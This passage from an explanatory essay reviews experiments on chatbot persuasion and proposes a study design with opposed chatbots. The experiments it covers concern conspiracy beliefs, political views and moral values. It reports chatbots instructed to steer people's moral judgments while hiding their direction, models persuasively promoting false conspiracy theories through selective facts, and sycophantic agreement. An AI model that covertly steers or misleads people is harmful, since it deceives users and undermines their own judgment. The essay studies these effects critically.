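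A second quiz helps to interpret a shift that fades. If Ruth has forgotten about the weekend work and wants the consultancy again, the experimenter can remind her and see whether her informed preference returns. If she remembers the weekend work and wants the consultancy anyway, then probably either something other than the facts changed her mind in the first place, or she has since decided that the facts matter less. A lasting shift is not necessarily a good one, since people can hold on to a mistake for years.

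**Endorsement after learning how the influence worked.** The experimenter could show Ruth that the chatbot mentioned weekend work six times and the training budget once, have her read about the training budget, and then ask again which job she wants. If she keeps her new preference, it is less likely to depend on which facts the chatbot selected.

Existing experiments mostly warn people beforehand. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) told people in advance that a chatbot was meant to persuade them, showed them its exact instructions, and estimated that this reduced the chatbot's influence on all 60 political issues tested. But a warning can make people reject good reasons. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), where people discussed their misconceptions with a model, those who had heard that it was politically biased found it less persuasive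 and became less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. Researchers should therefore give the same kind of explanation to people who have used a balanced chatbot, to see how many would abandon a well-founded preference out of general distrust.

One test is whether people reach the same result with a different model. If Ruth chooses the water company after talking to one model but the consultancy after talking to another, her choice depends on more than the facts about the jobs. The six models in DeliberationBench passed this test quite well. Their effects on opinion did not differ significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, even though participants found some models much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

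Models can agree because they share a bias. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), voters discussed Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with one of three models from different companies before the 2024 American election. Nobody told the models to favour a candidate, but all three leaned towards Biden, and his lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The researchers also asked 18 models to vote 100 times each, and 16 of them chose Biden every time. A fourth model with the same leaning would probably have moved voters the same way and added little evidence that they were better informed.

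A stricter test would include models with deliberately different political leanings and a source that is not a chatbot. For Ruth's decision, some applicants could question a model while others spent the same time with a printed guide that both employers had checked. If the two groups learned the same facts but chose different jobs, the experimenter would have reason to look in the conversations for influences that were absent from the guide, such as flattery or a one-sided choice of examples.

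## Experiments in which a chatbot tries to change people's values

Researchers have also instructed chatbots to push people towards a particular opinion. Hewitt and colleagues call the shifts produced by conversations without such instructions modest by comparison. This matters for idealized preferences because a chatbot that informs Ruth or helps her reflect could push her in the same way, whether or not anyone intended it to. An experimenter therefore needs a way to recognize manipulation, and the change in a person's ratings is a poor guide to it.

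### Hidden influence and leading people astray

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts by whether they define it as bypassing reason, tricking people or pressuring them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give an influential account of the first kind, defining manipulation as hidden influence that the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. A careers website that secretly ranked employers by how much they paid it would manipulate Ruth in this sense. But people also commonly call guilt trips and nagging manipulation, though both are easy to notice.

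In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulating someone as trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Ideally, people believe what is true and attend to what is relevant, their desires fit what they think they have reason to do, and their emotions suit the situation. An influencer manipulates someone only if he thinks he is leading her away from these ideals, just as a speaker lies only if he believes that what he says is false. A recruiter who stirs up Ruth's fear of being left behind, knowing that it has no bearing on her choice, manipulates her even if she ignores him. He does not manipulate her if he sincerely thinks the fear is warranted. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is therefore not manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something worse.

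It is unclear whether a language model has the kind of intentions Noggle's account requires, but the people who write its instructions have such intentions. An experimenter can read those instructions and check what the chatbot left out.

Neither account depends on how large a shift is or how long it lasts. If the consultancy were about to go bankrupt, telling Ruth so would probably change her mind completely and permanently, and would help her greatly. A false rumour about the water company might lower her interest by only one point, but spreading it would still be deception, whether she saw through it the next day or believed it for years.

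### A chatbot that concealed its direction

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested hidden influence on moral judgments. They asked 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After rating each act, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. In four of the eight conversations the chatbot discussed the act, and in the other four it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

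The chatbot tried to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It brought up motives and pressures with people who had judged harshly, and foreseeable harm with people who had judged leniently. Its instructions were to make the final rating "more justified and more reflective" and never to reveal which way it was pushing.

The table shows the average ratings of the 26 returning participants whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions:

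| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot urged strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot urged leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot discussed something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

On the hidden-influence account, this looks like manipulation. It is less clear whether it counts on Noggle's account, because pointing out a mitigating fact that a harsh judge has overlooked can be good advice. But the participant's rating, not the facts of the case, determined which way the chatbot argued. That fits a third account, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which the philosopher Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons".

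Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the influence. This is weak evidence, because one chatbot discussed nepotism and the other pets, which makes the ratings hard to compare, and because people can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still find it convincing. Asking participants afterwards which way they thought the chatbot had been pushing would have been a more direct test.

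It is also doubtful that the participants' values changed. When the chatbot urged leniency, they judged the acts less immoral but did not significantly change how much punishment they thought the wrongdoers deserved.

### Drift towards the middle of the scale

The main weakness of the experiment is that the chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle. Someone who rates an act 8 today may usually think of it as a 7, so her next rating will probably be lower even if nobody talks to her. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. This regression to the mean would look just like successful persuasion. The steady average in the last row of the table doesn't rule it out, because that row combines high and low ratings, and a fall in one group can offset a rise in the other.

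Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the acts in the control conversations into those that participants had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Right after the conversations, neither group of ratings had moved detectably, whereas the ratings of the acts that the chatbot had discussed had. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect. (Some of it might come from discussing the act at all, since no chatbot discussed the acts without pushing.)

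The evidence that the effect lasted is much weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this to show that the persuasion persisted, but it also means the gap between the groups was narrowing. Suppose the control ratings stayed at 7.5 at first and then fell to 7.0, while the persuaded ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. The chatbot would have had no lasting effect, even though the persuaded ratings never recovered. Ruling this out requires comparing the change from the first rating to the last in both groups, which the control analysis does not do.

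The reported effect sizes are unreliable too. For the follow-up, the abstract gives a largest effect of 2.069, while the text gives 2.269. More seriously, these figures appear to be standard deviations rather than effect sizes. Cohen's *d* for a change of this kind is the average change divided by its standard deviation. With 26 people, an average rise of 1.48 points and a standard deviation of 2.269 give almost exactly the published *p*-value of 0.008, after correction for three comparisons. A true *d* of 2.269 would give a far smaller *p*-value.

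Dividing the average changes by these figures gives effects for strictness of 0.79 right after the conversation and 0.65 two weeks later. The effects for leniency are 0.54 and 0.51. These are still sizeable, but they don't support the researchers' claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks.

### What makes political chatbots persuasive

Political experiments avoid the problem of drift by assigning the direction in advance and comparing people with a control group. In the largest, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how much several changes added to the average effect:

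| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o in place of an earlier one | 3.5 |
| A conversation in place of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, in place of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Instructing the chatbot to reframe the issue in moral terms was less persuasive than giving it the basic instruction. Giving people a lot of information worked best, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

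This is less reassuring because the most persuasive methods also tended to make models less accurate. When told to focus on facts and evidence, the later GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, 78% of them accurate. The errors do not seem to be what persuaded people, since when the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that makes many claims probably just gets a larger share of them wrong.

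People are bad at noticing false claims in these conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and equally associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. If participants say they feel well informed after a conversation, the experimenter still has to check whether what they learned is true.

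The number of claims also seems to explain why the chatbots outperformed champion debaters. When the researchers limited a chatbot to the debaters' speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Comparing two chatbots that argue opposite sides is therefore a poor test of which side has the better case if one makes more claims than the other.

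Personal data added little to persuasion, but a chatbot that has such data about Ruth may be more likely to confirm her mistakes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages that invited agreement with claims the model should have questioned. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The users were invented and another model judged the answers, so the study does not show how real people would react.

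### Conspiracy beliefs and the effect of evidence

Conspiracy theories allow a clearer test of whether persuasion works through reasons, because researchers can usually say which side the evidence supports. In an experiment published in 2024 by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 then argued against the theory. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs serve emotional or social needs and hardly respond to evidence.

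The same researchers have since tried to find out which part of the conversation matters. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans and changed one feature at a time. Confidence is on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Experiment | Version | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First | Original conversation | 10.9 |
| | Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
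| | AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| | AI has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Original conversation | 14.6 |
| | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

The last row shows that regression to the mean explains little of the effect. Removing the evidence shrank the effect by about two-thirds, which is much better support for the idea that reasons persuaded people than anything in the moral-values experiment.

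Telling participants about the AI's aim made no detectable difference, but the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points or more, over half of the original effect, so a moderate effect of disclosure could have gone undetected. The 60 political issues on which disclosure did reduce a chatbot's influence also differ, since on many of them the evidence does not favour one side so clearly.

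Other replications suggest that people were not simply deferring to a machine. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that beliefs fell even when participants thought the AI was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and labeled the chatbot either "AI" or "human", reports a similar result for health beliefs. But when Costello, Pennycook and Rand pooled three experiments, the effect was larger among people who trusted AI more, though it was still 10.7 points among those with fairly low trust.

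### The same method in both directions

The conspiracy experiments above moved people towards the better-supported view. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the method works equally well in the other direction. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that argued for it or one that argued against it. In the first three experiments, a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows how far each chatbot moved belief on a scale from 0 to 100:

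| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

(A seventh, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when its instructions were to promote it, and lowered belief by 14 points.)

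Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as persuasive when it argued for the theories as when it argued against them. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, and found both chatbots about equally unbiased. Their ratings did not show that one of the chatbots was misleading them.

Requiring accurate claims helped the side with the better evidence, but the other side could still mislead people. GPT-4o's effect fell partly because it failed to make the case for the theory in some conversations. When it did make the case, it kept 64% of its usual effect, partly by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

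These results undermine the idea that a lasting shift reveals an idealized preference. A lasting shift is evidence of an idealized preference only if shifts towards that preference are more likely to last than shifts away from it. Suppose that a chatbot pushes 100 undecided accountants towards the consultancy, 30 of them switch to it, and 12 still prefer it a month later. A second chatbot pushes another 100 towards the water company and gets the same numbers. Because the researchers assigned the accountants at random, the two groups would have had much the same preferences if informed. We therefore can't infer from the 12 lasting switches in each group which job the accountants would have preferred if informed.

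No experiment so far has shown all of this at once. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues randomized the direction, but for good ethical reasons they corrected the misled participants immediately, so nobody knows how long those beliefs would have lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues used a politically balanced set of positions and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, but they did not report whether opposite positions on the same issue lasted equally well. Teng and colleagues followed up both directions without randomizing them. Given this evidence, steering can probably last in either direction, and an experimenter who treats durability as a sign of better judgment would have to show that it can't.

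The corrections help test another sign of better judgment, which is whether people keep a new opinion after learning how someone influenced it. In the first experiment, after promoting a conspiracy theory, the chatbot told participants in a second conversation that it had misled them, and it rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, corrections reversed the effect of arguing for a theory but not the effect of arguing against it, so only the better-supported shift remained. But the correction also argued against the theory, as the fall below the starting level shows, so a fairer test would give the same treatment to people persuaded in either direction.

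### An experiment with opposed chatbots

Such a test could use several thousand accountants who, like Ruth, would consider both jobs and have at least two months to decide. The researchers would randomly assign each one, whatever their initial preference, to a chatbot that argues for the consultancy, one that argues for the water company, or one that takes no side.

All three chatbots would use the same list of twelve facts, which both employers have checked. Each would have to mention every fact, add no others, and keep to the same limits on length and speed. The two advocates would then differ only in emphasis, tone and the order of the facts. Another pair of advocates could each choose six facts from the list, which would show how much of their influence comes from choosing which facts to mention.

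Participants would rate their preference from 0 (certainly the water company) to 100 (certainly the consultancy) before the conversation, right after it and a month later. The researchers would then tell them which way their chatbot had been pushing, show them the opposing chatbot's case and the full list of facts, and ask again. A few days later, they would ask each participant for a final rating and whether she accepts the way she arrived at it. The delay gives any annoyance at the disclosure time to fade. The results might look like this:

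| Average preference | Before | Right after | A month later | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for the consultancy | 55 | 66 | 60 | 50 |
| Chatbot for the water company | 55 | 40 | 42 | 46 |
| Neutral chatbot | 55 | 51 | 50 | 48 |

The gap between the first two rows measures steering. In this invented example, the gap is 26 points right after the conversation and still 18 a month later, so much of the steering lasts. The gap shrinks to 4 points once everyone has seen both cases. All three groups end up 5 to 9 points closer to the water company than they began, and this shared movement is the part most likely to come from the facts.

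The average of the two advocates' groups would be misleading if one advocate were more persuasive than the other. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude was more effective at arguing for the theories and Gemini at arguing against them, so researchers should use several models and check the result against the neutral group. The neutral group also needs a disclosure so that it can be compared with the advocates' groups.

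If a large gap remained after the disclosure, the steering might still be affecting the accountants, or there might be no single answer to what they would want if informed, because it depends on which case they hear first. Their forecasts of weekends, savings and tiredness would help to distinguish these explanations. If one group's forecasts were clearly worse, its chatbot probably left it with a false picture of the jobs. If both groups forecast equally well and still wanted different jobs, it would become more plausible that there is no single answer.

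The experiment would need about 600 people assigned to each advocate to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap, if individual preferences have a standard deviation of 25 points. The advocates would also have to get every fact right, because participants would spend a month under their influence before anyone told them about it.
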